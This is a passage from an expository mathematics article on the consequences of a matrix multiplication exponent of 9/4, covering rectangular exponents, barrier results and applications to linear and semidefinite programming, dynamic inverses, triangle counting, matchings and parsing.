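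3. Lengthening the second polynomial by a small percentage therefore raises g by at least p₁·s/(s + c₁₂·r) times that percentage. Lengthening the first raises it by at least p₂·r/(r + c₂₁·s) times. Lengthening both raises g by exactly the same percentage, so

p₁·s/(s + c₁₂·r) + p₂·r/(r + c₂₁·s) ≤ 1 for all r and s.

If all three parameters equal p and all offsets are 1/2, setting r = s gives 4p/3 ≤ 1, or p ≤ 3/4, which is the square bound again. In general, clearing denominators leaves a quadratic in r/s, which is nonnegative for all positive ratios only if

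√(c₁₂·c₂₁) ≥ √(p₁p₂) − √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = cos² θ₁ and p₂ = cos² θ₂, the right-hand side is cos(θ₁ + θ₂). Each pair of positions gives one such inequality. Because the two offsets at each position add to at most 1, all three inequalities can hold only if θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ is at least 90°.

### From the angles to the curve

For the shape (1, k, 1) we need the largest value of p₁ + k·p₂ + p₃, and it occurs when the angles add up to exactly 90°. For a fixed sum θ₁ + θ₃,

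cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₃ = 1 + cos(θ₁ + θ₃)·cos(θ₁ − θ₃),

which is largest when the two angles are equal. Then θ₂ = 90° − 2θ₁, and with x = cos² θ₁ the quantity to maximise is 2x + 4kx(1 − x). If k is at most 1/2, this increases all the way to x = 1, where it equals 2. For larger k the maximum is at x = (1 + 2k)/(4k), and its value is (1 + 2k)²/(4k), which is 1 + k + 1/(4k).

For general shapes Uznański used a classical inequality of Wolstenholme. If three angles β₁, β₂ and β₃ add up to 180°, then for all real u, v and w,

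2(vw·cos β₁ + uw·cos β₂ + uv·cos β₃) ≤ u² + v² + w².

Setting βᵢ = 2θᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3 and choosing u, v and w so that vw = a, uw = b and uv = c gives the general formula. Equality requires a triangle with angles β₁, β₂ and β₃ and sides proportional to bc, ca and ab. Such a triangle exists only if the longest side, ab, is shorter than the sum of the other two, that is, if c(a+b) > ab. When c(a+b) = ab, the triangle collapses to a line segment and the formula gives a + b.

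For any γ > 0, Strassen's theorem guarantees an identity for some fixed block sizes, with an exponent within γ of the bound. The algorithm applies this one identity recursively. The duality argument does not construct the identity, but its existence is enough, because the identity does not depend on n. The bounds hold over the rational numbers, so we can choose an identity with rational coefficients. The intermediate numbers then stay short, as in Pass's algorithm for square matrices, so the same exponents hold on the word RAM.

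### What the square value forces

The theorem ω = 9/4 also gives lower bounds for rectangular products. Suppose that an algorithm of Strassen's type multiplies a u × v matrix by a v × w matrix with r products. By the symmetry described above, r products also suffice for v × w times w × u, and for w × u times u × v. We can nest the three algorithms by letting the entries of the first pair of matrices be blocks, and the entries of those blocks be blocks again. The outer dimensions multiply to u·v·w, and so do the inner ones, so the result is an algorithm for square matrices of side uvw with r³ products. The rank for such matrices is at least (uvw)^(9/4), and therefore

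r ≥ (uvw)^(3/4).

This is the number of multiplications in the schoolbook method, raised to the power 3/4. Circuits of any other form, including those with divisions, need at least half as many nonscalar operations, by the same argument as for square matrices. In terms of exponents,

ω(a,b,c) ≥ 3(a+b+c)/4 and ω(k) ≥ 3(2+k)/4.

The bound for ω(k) is better than the size bound when 2/3 < k < 2. It exceeds 2 when k > 2/3, so α is at most 2/3. This argument uses only the value of ω from OpenAI's manuscript. *Go Check Yourself* rebuilt and checked the Lean proof of that value.

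The table compares the better of the two lower bounds with the October curve. The last column gives the exponent we get by splitting the matrices into square blocks and using only ω = 9/4.

| k | Lower bound on ω(k) | Upper bound on ω(k) | Cutting into squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.125 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.017 | 2.15 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.1125 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.625 | 2.667 | 2.75 |
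| 2 | 3 | 3.125 | 3.25 |

For k between 2/3 and 2, the gap between the bounds is (k−1)²/(4k). It grows only quadratically with the distance from k = 1, so the exponent of a nearly square product is almost determined. For k = 0.95, the bounds are 2.2125 and 2.2132. When the inner dimension is shorter than n, the gap is at most 1/24 (about 0.042), at k = 2/3. Over all shapes (1, k, 1), the largest gap is 1/8, at k = 2.

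These small gaps matter little when an algorithm balances a rectangular product against other work. The algorithm in the earlier example has one part that takes time n^(3−k) and another that multiplies an n × n^k matrix by an n^k × n matrix. Cutting the matrices into squares gave a total time of n^2.2. With the curve, the best choice is k = (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854, and the total falls to about n^2.146. A better rectangular algorithm could lower this further, but not below n^(15/7), or about n^2.143, if it is an arithmetic circuit.

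The lower bound is useful only for large matrices. For an n × m matrix times an m × n matrix, with m at most n, the bound exceeds the number of output entries, n², only if m is greater than about 2.52·n^(2/3). For n = 1,000,000, m must be greater than roughly 25,200.

A similar rule holds for reductions between collections of rectangular products. Vrana and Zuiddam cite a theorem of Wigderson and Zuiddam that if one collection reduces to another, the sum of (uvw)^κ over the products in the first collection is at most the same sum over the second. Here uvw is the schoolbook count of a product, and κ = (4 − ω)/(7 − 2ω), which we now know to be 7/10. Suppose, for example, that we want to replace one large product with smaller ones, each with a thousandth of its schoolbook count. Cutting into blocks takes 1,000 smaller products. Any such reduction needs at least 1000^0.7, or about 126, whatever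 the shapes.

### Which rectangular exponents are exact

The lower bounds above do not show that the October curve is optimal, except for square products. For any shape with c(a+b) > ab, the curve exceeds the size bound by (ab − bc − ca)²/(4abc), which is positive. It exceeds 3(a+b+c)/4 by

((ab − bc)² + (bc − ca)² + (ca − ab)²)/(8abc),

which is zero only if a = b = c.

OpenAI's November work goes further than the rotation argument. Maier reports that the Lean formalisation also proves exact statements for rectangular shapes, and that the corollaries concern products with one short dimension. He does not list the shapes or the exponents. If they include a lower bound that matches the curve just above k = 1/2, then α = 1/2, but this does not follow from ω = 9/4 together with the October bounds. Those results establish the following:

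- **Square products, a = b = c:** the exponent is exactly 9a/4.
- **Shapes with a ≥ b ≥ c and c(a+b) ≤ ab:** the exponent is exactly a + b. In particular, ω(k) = 2 for k ≤ 1/2.
- **All other shapes:** the exponent is at least the larger of a + b and 3(a+b+c)/4, and at most (ab + bc + ca)²/(4abc).
- **The dual exponent:** α is at least 1/2 and at most 2/3.

The running time of an algorithm that uses the curve depends only on the upper bound, so it holds even if the curve is not exact. Exactness matters for claims of optimality, such as the claim that no arithmetic circuit can multiply an n × n^0.8 matrix by an n^0.8 × n matrix in fewer than n^2.1125 operations.

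Spectral points form a compact space, so one of them attains the maximum sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 9/4. The angle constraint allows this sum only for the triple (3/4, 3/4, 3/4), so the November theorem implies that this triple occurs. The triple gives another proof of the lower bound 3(a+b+c)/4. Strassen had shown that the sizes that spectral points assign to 2 × 2 multiplication fill the whole interval from 4 to 2^ω, so the sum takes every value from 2 to 9/4. For k = 0.8, the curve is exact if some spectral point has the triple (0.8125, 0.609, 0.8125), where the middle value is 1 − 1/(4k²) rounded to three places. Otherwise, ω(0.8) is smaller than 2.1125.

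### A limit on the October method

The barrier that Amanov and colleagues found at 9/4 extends to every matrix shape. The five ingredients of the October proof cannot give a better upper bound on any ω(a,b,c). Four are the facts about polynomial products from the proof of ω ≤ 9/4. The fifth separates computations that share a factor into independent ones, which requires an auxiliary polynomial product.

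A proof may chain these steps, run them side by side, nest them, and permute the roles of the three matrices. The barrier theorem shows that no such combination gives a smaller exponent than the October bound. It does so without searching for the best combination, which looks difficult because there are infinitely many steps and the useful ones may involve very large matrices. For each shape, there is a function on formal combinations of polynomial products that never increases under a permitted step, and its value for the rectangular product corresponds to the October bound. A derivation of a smaller exponent would have to increase this function at some step, which is impossible.

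The barrier applies only to derivations from these five ingredients, whereas the bound 3(a+b+c)/4 applies to all circuits. For k = 0.8, the five ingredients cannot give an exponent below 2.1125. A sixth ingredient might, but the rotation argument rules out anything below 2.1. Turning the barrier into a lower bound would require showing that the function extends to a spectral point, which must respect every reduction between tensors, not only those that the five ingredients generate.

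Every upper bound on ω so far came from a reduction whose inequality for the exponent changes from true to false only once as the exponent grows. Strassen showed that one can also bound ω using inequalities that fail for some exponents and hold again for larger ones. Such inequalities can occur when both sides of a reduction contain matrix products. Vrana and Zuiddam extended this method from matrix multiplication to every tensor over the complex numbers. Because ω = 9/4, it cannot improve the exponent for square matrices, but it might still give faster algorithms for the shapes between the October curve and the known lower bounds.

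## Linear programs, semidefinite programs and inverses under updates

Some algorithms repeatedly use the inverse of a matrix that changes only a little between uses. Recomputing the inverse takes n^(9/4) operations each time. Correcting the old inverse is often faster, and after n^k changes the correction is a product of an n × n^k matrix and an n^k × n matrix. The running times of these algorithms therefore depend on α and the rectangular curve as well as on ω.

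### Correcting an inverse

Suppose that an n × n matrix M becomes M + UCVᵀ, where U and V have r columns and C is a diagonal r × r matrix. Woodbury's identity gives the new inverse:

(M + UCVᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − M⁻¹U(C⁻¹ + VᵀM⁻¹U)⁻¹VᵀM⁻¹

The only new inverse on the right side is that of an r × r matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 7) has the inverse with rows (3.5, −1.5) and (−2, 1). If the 7 becomes an 8, then r = 1, U = V = (0, 1), and the r × r matrix is the single number 1 + 1 = 2. The correction is half the product of the old inverse's second column, (−1.5, 1), and its second row, (−2, 1). Subtracting it from the old inverse gives the new one, with rows (2, −0.75) and (−1, 0.5).

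### Linear programs

A linear program asks for the vector x that minimises cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. We take n variables and a number of constraints proportional to n. Interior-point methods start where all entries of x are positive and follow a curve towards the optimum, in about √n steps. Each step has to preserve Ax = b, so the method removes the part of its intended move that would violate these equations. It finds this part by multiplying a vector by the projection matrix

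P = √W·Aᵀ(AWAᵀ)⁻¹A·√W,

where W is a diagonal matrix of weights that depends on the current point. Computing the inverse afresh at every step would take n^(2.75) operations in total. In 1989 Pravin Vaidya reduced this to n^2.5.

In 2018 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song found a faster way to maintain P. The method still works if each weight in P is slightly out of date, so the algorithm can wait to update a weight until it has drifted too far. The weights also move slowly, because the squares of their relative changes in one step add up to at most a constant. If r weights drift by a constant factor over T steps, each has a relative change of about 1/T per step. The squares add up to about r/T², so T must be at least about √r.

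The algorithm waits until n^a weights are overdue and then corrects the inverse. This choice of a determines the running time:

- If a is at most α, a correction takes n² operations. It happens once in n^(a/2) steps, so all such corrections together take n^(2.5−a/2).
- Sometimes a larger number of weights, n^k, becomes overdue. This happens at most about n^((1−k)/2) times, so the total is n^(ω(k)+(1−k)/2). For k = 1 this is n^ω.
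- Between corrections, every step has to allow for up to n^a overdue weights, which takes n^(1+a) operations. Over √n steps this adds up to n^(1.5+a).

A larger a makes corrections rarer but the steps between them slower. The two effects balance at a = 2/3, where both totals are n^(2+1/6). With a equal to the smaller of α and 2/3, the running time is at most

n^ω + n^(2.5−α/2) + n^(2+1/6),

up to logarithmic factors in the accuracy. One more obstacle is that multiplying P by a full vector takes n² operations, or n^2.5 over all steps. Cohen, Lee and Song avoided this by choosing the moves at random so that they are sparse. Jan van den Brand then achieved the same running time without randomness in *A Deterministic Linear Program Solver in Current Matrix Multiplication Time* (2019).

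*Faster Dynamic Matrix Inverse for Faster LPs* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2020) lowered the last term to n^(2+1/18). The algorithm sorts the overdue weights into several levels by age. New changes enter the smallest level, which the algorithm rebuilds often and quickly. When a level is full, its contents move to the next larger one, which needs rebuilding less often. A triangular factorisation keeps the levels separate, so the algorithm can rebuild a small level without redoing the work on larger ones.

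The table compares the exponents at ω = 9/4 and α = 1/2 with those from the older bounds, α ≥ 0.321334 and ω < 2.371177. The older bound on ω is from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026).

| Term | August 2026 | ω = 9/4, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| n^ω | 2.371 | 2.25 |
| n^(2.5−α/2) | 2.339 | 2.25 |
| n^(2+1/6), Cohen, Lee and Song | 2.167 | 2.167 |
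| n^(2+1/18), Jiang and colleagues | 2.056 | 2.056 |

Solving a linear program therefore takes time n^(9/4). The new square exponent alone would not have given this bound, because with the old α the second term would have kept the total at n^2.339. The second term does not exceed the first once α is at least 1/2. Batches of intermediate size do not raise the total, since their exponent on the October curve is 1.5 + k/2 + 1/(4k), which equals 2.25 at k = 1/2 and k = 1 and is smaller in between.

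For example, with n = 1,000,000, the method takes about 1,000 steps. It corrects the inverse whenever 1,000 weights are overdue, which happens roughly once every 32 steps. Each of the roughly 32 corrections takes 10^12 operations, ignoring constants and logarithms. Together they take about 3 × 10^13 operations, the same as one full inversion.

The improvement by Jiang and colleagues does not affect the total under either the August bounds or the new ones. It would matter only if ω were below 2 + 1/6, and their main example, a time of n^2.055, is for ω = 2 and α = 1. *A faster algorithm for solving general LPs*, the published version of their paper, presents the old last term as a gap between the times for linear systems and linear programs. At ω = 9/4, the best general upper bounds for the two problems are the same, n^(9/4).

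ω = 9/4 does not imply an n^(9/4) lower bound for linear programming. A linear program can express a linear system, since every unrestricted variable is the difference of two nonnegative ones, but the best proven lower bound for solving a single system is n². The theorem does limit algorithms that explicitly compute the inverse of AWAᵀ, which takes n^(9/4) arithmetic operations for general A, so a faster solver would have to avoid computing it. This step is already no obstacle for dense programs with far more inequalities than variables, which known algorithms solve in time nearly linear in the size of the input.

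### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program replaces the vector x ≥ 0 with a symmetric n × n matrix X that is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Given symmetric matrices C and A₁, …, A_m and numbers b₁, …, b_m, the task is to maximise the trace of CX, subject to the trace of A_iX being b_i for every i. If all the given matrices are diagonal, this is a linear program. A well-known use is Goemans and Williamson's approximation algorithm for splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

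For m ≤ n, Song and Zhang (2026), in *A Matrix Lee–Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming*, gave a randomised algorithm with running time

n^ω + n²·m^(3/2),

again up to logarithmic factors in the accuracy. Earlier interior-point methods took √n·(mn² + n^ω), and cutting-plane methods, which repeatedly slice off part of the search region, took m·(mn² + n^ω). The next table gives the exponents of n for various m.

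| m | Better earlier method, August ω | Better earlier method, ω = 9/4 | Song and Zhang, ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 2.371 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| n^(1/6) | 2.538 | 2.417 | 2.25 |
| n^(1/4) | 2.621 | 2.5 | 2.375 |
| n^(1/2) | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| n^(3/4) | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.125 |
| n | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

For m ≥ √n, a smaller ω does not speed up the earlier methods, and the gain comes from taking fewer steps. An interior-point method uses a barrier, a function that becomes infinite at the edge of the feasible region, and the choice of barrier determines the number of steps. The usual logarithmic barrier requires about √n steps. For linear programs it has one term for each inequality, so writing an inequality twice increases the bound on the number of steps without changing the region.

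Lee and Aaron Sidford had removed this defect for linear programs with a barrier based on large ellipsoids inside the region. The barrier weights each inequality according to how much it restricts the ellipsoid, and the weights add up to the number of variables. Song and Zhang extended this idea to matrices, where there are infinitely many inequalities. Their barrier needs only about √m steps.

Fewer steps help only if each one stays cheap, and this is where the rectangular exponents come in. A step has to apply all m constraint matrices to a block of q random vectors. Song and Zhang's algorithm does this with three kinds of product:

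- the m constraint matrices, stacked into one mn × n matrix, times an n × q matrix
- an n × n matrix times an n × mq matrix
- an m × m matrix times an m × nq matrix

For m ≤ √n they use q ≈ m. If m = n^s, the first product has dimensions n^(1+s), n and n^s. By the October bounds it takes n²m operations, the number of entries in the stacked matrix, for all s up to (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The laser method gave this bound only up to s = 0.321. At m = √n the first product takes n^2.5 operations, and the other two take at most n^2.25 and n^2.042. About √m steps of n²m operations each give the term n²·m^(3/2).

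When m exceeds √n, processing a block of m vectors takes slightly too long, so the algorithm computes a full estimate only about once every m^(1/6) rounds. In between, it estimates the changes using about m^(2/3) vectors.

When m is below n^(1/4), factorising an n × n matrix at every step would be the bottleneck, taking √m·n^(9/4) operations in total. The algorithm instead reuses an old factorisation and corrects for changes in the matrix since then, using about m products of an n × n matrix with an n × m² matrix. Since m² is at most √n and α is at least 1/2, each product takes only n² operations.

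The value of ω now affects this running time only for m up to n^(1/6), where the total is n^(9/4). It matters more when m is about n², where an earlier interior-point method takes time m^ω. That time has fallen from n^4.742 to n^4.5. None of these running times has a matching lower bound. For m = n, reading the mn² input numbers takes only n³ of the n^3.5 operations.

### One entry at a time

In the dynamic inverse problem, a matrix changes one entry at a time, and after each change the algorithm must be able to return any entry of the inverse exactly. It can't take an occasional slow step or work with approximations, as a linear programming solver can with its weights. Woodbury's identity with r = 1 takes n² operations per change, and no method that writes out the whole inverse can do better, because one change can alter all n² entries.

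In 2004 Piotr Sankowski avoided writing out the new inverse. If A₀ is an old version of the matrix and A the current one, then A = A₀T for some matrix T, and A⁻¹ = T⁻¹A₀⁻¹. Changing an entry in column j of A changes only column j of T. So after t changes, T and T⁻¹ each differ from the identity in at most t columns. In the example above, T has rows (1, −1.5) and (0, 2), and T⁻¹ has rows (1, 0.75) and (0, 0.5). The top left entry of the new inverse is the first row of T⁻¹ times the first column of the old inverse, which is 3.5 − 0.75·2 = 2.

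Van den Brand, Nanongkai and Saranurak (2019), in *Dynamic Matrix Inverse*, split T into two factors, A = A₀T₁T₂. The matrix T₁ collects up to n^v older changes, and T₂ the latest n^u, where u ≤ v. The algorithm stores T₁⁻¹ in full but never writes out T₂, since even that would take too long. After reordering rows and columns, T₂ and its inverse have the form

```
T₂  =  ( D  0 )        T₂⁻¹  =  (  D⁻¹    0 )
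       ( E  I )                 ( -ED⁻¹   I )
```

where D is at most n^u × n^u. To find a row of T₂⁻¹, the algorithm needs only D⁻¹ and at most one row of E. It computes the required entries of D and E on demand from T₁⁻¹ and a list of recent changes.

Three costs determine the time per change:

1. Each change or query needs about n^u entries of T₂, and each takes n^v operations. This gives n^(u+v).
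2. After n^u changes, the algorithm merges T₂ into T₁ and resets T₂ to the identity. The merger is a product of type ω(1,u,v), so its share per change is n^(ω(1,u,v)−u).
3. After n^v changes, it computes a new A₀⁻¹ and resets both factors. The share per change is n^(ω(v)−v).

The work behind the second and third costs would be done in bursts, but a standard technique spreads it evenly, so the bound holds for every change. With the 2019 exponents, the best balance was n^1.407. Uznański inserted the October bounds and found u ≈ 0.5032 and v ≈ 0.8067, where all three exponents are about 1.3099. Each change or query then takes n^1.30992 operations, after n^2.25 operations to compute the initial inverse. For n = 1,000,000, the first reset happens after about 1,000 changes and the second after about 69,000.

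Better rectangular bounds could hardly improve this. Suppose the three costs are all at most n^x. Multiplying matrices of type (1, u, v) requires an exponent of at least 1 + v, so x ≥ 1 + v − u. Adding x ≥ u + v gives x ≥ 1/2 + v. ω = 9/4 also implies ω(v) ≥ 3(2+v)/4, so the third cost gives x ≥ 3/2 − v/4. The last two bounds on x together imply x ≥ 1.3. In 2019 the algorithm would have reached n^1.25 if rectangular products took linear time, but ω = 9/4 rules this out.

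A simpler version of the algorithm handles changes to whole columns and returns whole rows of the inverse. Its running time has two terms, n^(1+v) and n^(ω(v)−v), which gave a bound of n^1.529 in 2019. Setting v = 1/2 now makes both terms exactly n^1.5. This matches the bound that van den Brand and colleagues computed for the ideal case of linear-time products, because the algorithm needs only ω(1/2) = 2 to reach it.

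### Reachability in a changing graph

Suppose that edges appear in and disappear from a directed graph with n vertices, and we want to know after each change whether a path leads from vertex s to vertex t. A fresh search takes up to n² steps. To use the dynamic inverse instead, give every edge from i to j a weight X_ij, put zeros elsewhere, and consider

(I − X)⁻¹ = I + X + X² + X³ + …

Entry (s, t) of X^ℓ is the sum, over all walks of ℓ edges from s to t, of the product of the weights along the walk. If the weights are variables, the terms for different walks cannot cancel, because all their coefficients are positive. For s ≠ t, entry (s, t) of the inverse is therefore nonzero exactly when t is reachable from s.

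The algorithm replaces the variables with random numbers modulo a prime p. With edges 1→2 of weight 3 and 2→3 of weight 5, entry (1, 3) of the inverse is 15, and it becomes 0 if either edge is removed. Adding an edge 1→3 of weight p − 15 would also make the entry 0, even though paths from 1 to 3 exist, but such false zeros are rare. By Cramer's rule, the entry is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most n in the weights, and a nonzero polynomial of degree n vanishes at a random point with probability at most n/p. For p ≈ n³, this bound is about 1/n², and numbers modulo p fit into a constant number of computer words.

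Inserting or deleting an edge changes one entry of I − X, so each update takes time n^1.30992. Looking up a new pair s and t takes the same time. If the pair is fixed, the algorithm can recompute its entry after every change and answer immediately. The column version allows all edges into one vertex to change together, takes time n^1.5, and can then list every vertex reachable from s. Similar reductions cover the rank and determinant of a changing matrix.

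### Lower bounds for updates

Van den Brand and colleagues also stated three conjectures about matrix–vector products with hints, which they proposed as an explanation for why they could not split T into three useful factors. In the simplest, an algorithm receives a 0/1 matrix M, later a matrix V, and finally an index i, and must output M times column i of V. It can compute the whole product MV once V arrives, or wait for i and multiply M by one column. They conjectured that no algorithm can beat both options at once, even with polynomial time to prepare M. In another conjecture, M consists of rows selected from a larger matrix, and the algorithm receives the selection only later. The last conjecture concerns products uᵀMv with hints for all three factors, and it implied a lower bound for entry changes that matched their algorithm's n^1.407.

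*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted all three, using a fast algorithm for selected entries of thin matrix products. The conditional lower bounds therefore no longer show that the dynamic algorithms are optimal. The reductions run from the hinted problems to the dynamic inverse, so a faster algorithm for a hinted problem does not give a faster one for the inverse. It is open whether n^1.30992 is close to optimal for entry changes.

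For column changes, ω = 9/4 gives a lower bound without any conjecture. Starting from the identity matrix, one can replace its n columns one by one with those of an arbitrary matrix, then query all n rows of the inverse. These n changes and n queries invert the matrix, which takes n^(9/4) arithmetic operations, so a change and a query together take at least n^(5/4) on average. Van den Brand and colleagues had noted this bound as n^(ω−1). For entry changes, the same argument gives a bound of only n^(1/4) per change, because filling the matrix takes n² changes.

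| Change and query | Upper bound in 2019 | Upper bound now | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry, one entry | n^1.407 | n^1.30992 | n^0.25 |
| One column, one row | n^1.529 | n^1.5 | n^1.25 |
| One column, one row, with the next n positions known | n^1.373 | n^1.25 | n^1.25 |

In the last row of the table, the algorithm is given in advance which columns will change and which rows it must return, but not the new values. It can then group the work into square matrix products, which takes n^(ω−1) operations per change. The lower-bound argument uses a fixed order of columns and rows, so it also applies here, and the exponent is exactly ω − 1 = 5/4.

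Van den Brand and colleagues had observed that if computing a determinant takes n^ω operations, an algorithm that uses fewer for preprocessing must use n^ω to give its first answer, even if the matrix has not changed. This premise has now been proved for arithmetic algorithms, with ω = 9/4.

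## Triangles, cliques, matchings and parsing

Many problems about graphs and strings reduce to one or a few matrix products. Their running times fall to n^(9/4), or to a bound given by the exponent for rectangular matrix multiplication. The lower bound for matrix multiplication does not carry over to these problems in the same way, because their matrices contain only zeros and ones and the answer is often a single bit.

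### Counting triangles

The square of a graph's adjacency matrix A is enough to detect a triangle, and the cube also gives the number of triangles. Entry (i, i) of A³ is the number of three-edge walks that start and end at vertex i. Each triangle produces six such walks, because a walk can start at any of its three vertices and go in either direction. The trace of A³, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is therefore six times the number of triangles.

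Only A² requires fast multiplication. To get the trace, we multiply each entry of A² by the corresponding entry of A and add the results, which takes n² steps. For example, in the complete graph on four vertices, every off-diagonal entry of A² is 2. The sum over the 12 off-diagonal positions is 24, so there are 24/6 = 4 triangles. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this n^(9/4) method "one of the most striking algorithms avoiding exhaustive search".

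### Graphs with few edges

If a graph has m edges and m is much smaller than n², squaring the whole adjacency matrix is wasteful. In 1997 Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick chose a threshold Δ, used a direct search for vertices with at most Δ neighbours, and used a smaller matrix product for the rest.

- **Triangles with a low-degree vertex:** for each edge with a low-degree endpoint, go through that endpoint's neighbours and check whether they are also neighbours of the other endpoint. This takes about mΔ steps.
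- **Triangles with three high-degree vertices:** the degrees add up to 2m, so at most 2m/Δ vertices have a degree above Δ. Squaring the adjacency matrix of this part takes time (m/Δ)^(9/4).

The two times are equal when Δ = m^(5/13), and the total is then m^(18/13), or about m^1.385. For general ω the total is m^(2ω/(ω+1)), which was m^1.407 with the August bound and would have been m^(4/3) if ω were 2. For m = 10^13, the threshold is 100,000 neighbours and each part takes about 10^18 steps, ignoring constants, compared with about 2 × 10^17 if ω were 2. Listing all triangles takes up to m^(3/2) steps, or about 3 × 10^19. Once m exceeds n^(13/8), squaring the full matrix is faster.

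The same degree split can determine for every edge whether it lies in a triangle. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that the hard cases were thought to be graphs in which each of the n vertices has about √n neighbours. On these graphs, comparing neighbour lists edge by edge takes n² steps. With ω = 2, the degree split would have matched that but not beaten it. With ω = 9/4 and m = n^1.5, the split takes n^(27/13) steps, or about n^2.077, so it is slower than comparing the lists.

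For sparse graphs, we can also compute all of A², which gives the number of common neighbours of every pair of vertices. Multiplying an n × √n matrix by a √n × n matrix counts the two-edge paths through the √n vertices of highest degree, and this takes n² operations because α is at least 1/2. Every other vertex has at most 2m/√n neighbours, so at most 4m²/√n two-edge paths go through these vertices, and we can list them. The total is n² operations for m up to n^1.25, as Uznański notes for the corresponding product of any two sparse matrices. With the old bound on α, this worked only up to about n^1.16.

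### Transitive closure

The transitive closure of a directed graph shows, for every pair of vertices, whether a path leads from the first to the second. We can first merge vertices that can reach each other, which takes n² steps, and then number the rest so that every edge leads from a lower to a higher number. The adjacency matrix is now upper triangular, and its closure has a simple block form. Here P* is the closure of P, in which every vertex also reaches itself:

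```
M  =  ( P  Q )        M*  =  ( P*   P*QR* )
      ( 0  R )               ( 0    R*    )
```

The top right block is correct because a path from the first half to the second crosses over exactly once. The algorithm computes P* and R* recursively and then computes two Boolean products of half-size matrices. As with inversion, each level of the recursion takes about 0.42 times as long as the one above, so the total time is n^(9/4).

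Conversely, Boolean matrix multiplication reduces to transitive closure. The block matrix that reduced multiplication to inversion, with A and B above a diagonal of identity blocks, is also the adjacency matrix of a graph with three layers. The top right block of its closure is the Boolean product of A and B. Transitive closure and Boolean matrix multiplication therefore have the same exponent, as several researchers found around 1970.

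This is an equivalence, but it gives no lower bound of n^(9/4), because nobody has proved one for Boolean products. The algebraic analogue, computing (I − X)⁻¹ where X has a variable for every edge, has exponent exactly 9/4.

### Distances in undirected graphs

Raimund Seidel's algorithm of 1992 computes the distance between every two vertices of a connected undirected graph in which all edges have length 1.

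1. Compute A² and build a new graph that joins any two vertices at distance 1 or 2. Distances in the new graph are half the old ones, rounded up.
2. Compute the matrix T of distances in the new graph by the same method. The recursion stops when all vertices are adjacent.
3. The old distance from i to j is either 2T_ij or 2T_ij − 1. To decide which, compute the product TA. Its entry (i, j) is the sum of T_ik over all neighbours k of j. The distance is 2T_ij if this sum is at least T_ij times the number of neighbours, and 2T_ij − 1 otherwise.

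The test in step 3 works because the distances from i to j and from i to any neighbour of j differ by at most 1. If the distance to j is even, no neighbour has a smaller value than j after halving and rounding up. If it is odd, no neighbour has a larger value, and the neighbour just before j on a shortest path from i has a smaller one.

Take a path with vertices 1, 2, 3, 4 in this order. In the new graph, vertex 1 has distance 1 to vertices 2 and 3 and distance 2 to vertex 4. The only neighbour of 4 in the path is 3, so the sum for vertex 4 is 1. This is less than 2·1, so the distance from 1 to 4 in the path is 2·2 − 1 = 3. The neighbours of 3 in the path are 2 and 4, so the sum for vertex 3 is 1 + 2 = 3. This is at least 1·2, so the distance from 1 to 3 in the path is 2·1 = 2.

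Each round uses two matrix products and halves the largest distance, so there are about log n rounds and the total time is n^(9/4). Step 3 fails in directed graphs because the distances to neighbouring vertices can differ by much more than 1. The known algorithms for directed graphs take longer.

Boolean matrix multiplication also reduces to this problem. Consider an undirected graph with three layers, where A gives the edges between the first two layers and B gives those between the last two. The vertices for row i of A and column j of B are at distance 2 if entry (i, j) of the Boolean product is 1. Otherwise, they are at distance at least 4 or have no path between them. An algorithm that overestimates distances by less than a factor of 2 therefore still computes the Boolean product.

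### Perfect matchings

A perfect matching is a set of edges that contains every vertex exactly once. To test for one, give each edge between vertices i < j a variable x_ij. Put x_ij in position (i, j) of a matrix and −x_ij in position (j, i), with zeros elsewhere. William Tutte showed in 1947 that the determinant of this matrix is a nonzero polynomial exactly when the graph has a perfect matching. For four vertices the determinant is

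(x₁₂x₃₄ − x₁₃x₂₄ + x₁₄x₂₃)²,

with one term in the bracket for each way of pairing the vertices. If an edge is missing, its variable is zero and the terms that contain it disappear. The remaining terms cannot cancel because they contain different variables.

In 1979 László Lovász turned this into an algorithm by replacing the variables with random numbers modulo a prime p and computing one determinant, which now takes time n^(9/4). A nonzero determinant proves that a perfect matching exists. If one exists, the determinant is zero with probability at most n/p. In 2004 Marcin Mucha and Piotr Sankowski showed how to find a perfect matching in time n^ω.

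Computing a determinant has exponent exactly 9/4, but Lovász's algorithm only tests whether the determinant is the zero polynomial, and other methods can do that faster. For bipartite graphs, where every edge joins two fixed sides, a maximum-flow algorithm from 2022 takes time m^(1+o(1)). OpenAI's release of October 2026, as catalogued in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, includes an almost-linear-time algorithm for exact matching in general graphs. Since m is at most n², the exponent of perfect matching in dense graphs is 2 and no longer depends on ω.

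### Parsing

A context-free grammar describes a language by rules that replace a symbol with other symbols or letters. We can rewrite any such grammar so that each rule has the form S → PQ or S → letter, apart from a special rule for the empty string. Parsing a text of n letters then means finding which symbols can produce each of its substrings.

Let T_ij be the set of symbols that produce letters i + 1 through j. For substrings of two or more letters, S belongs to T_ij if there is a rule S → PQ and a position k between i and j such that P is in T_ik and Q is in T_kj. Trying every i, j and k takes n³ steps. The condition resembles a Boolean product of T with itself, but the closure formula for graphs does not apply because T is what we are solving for and the order in which we combine symbols matters.

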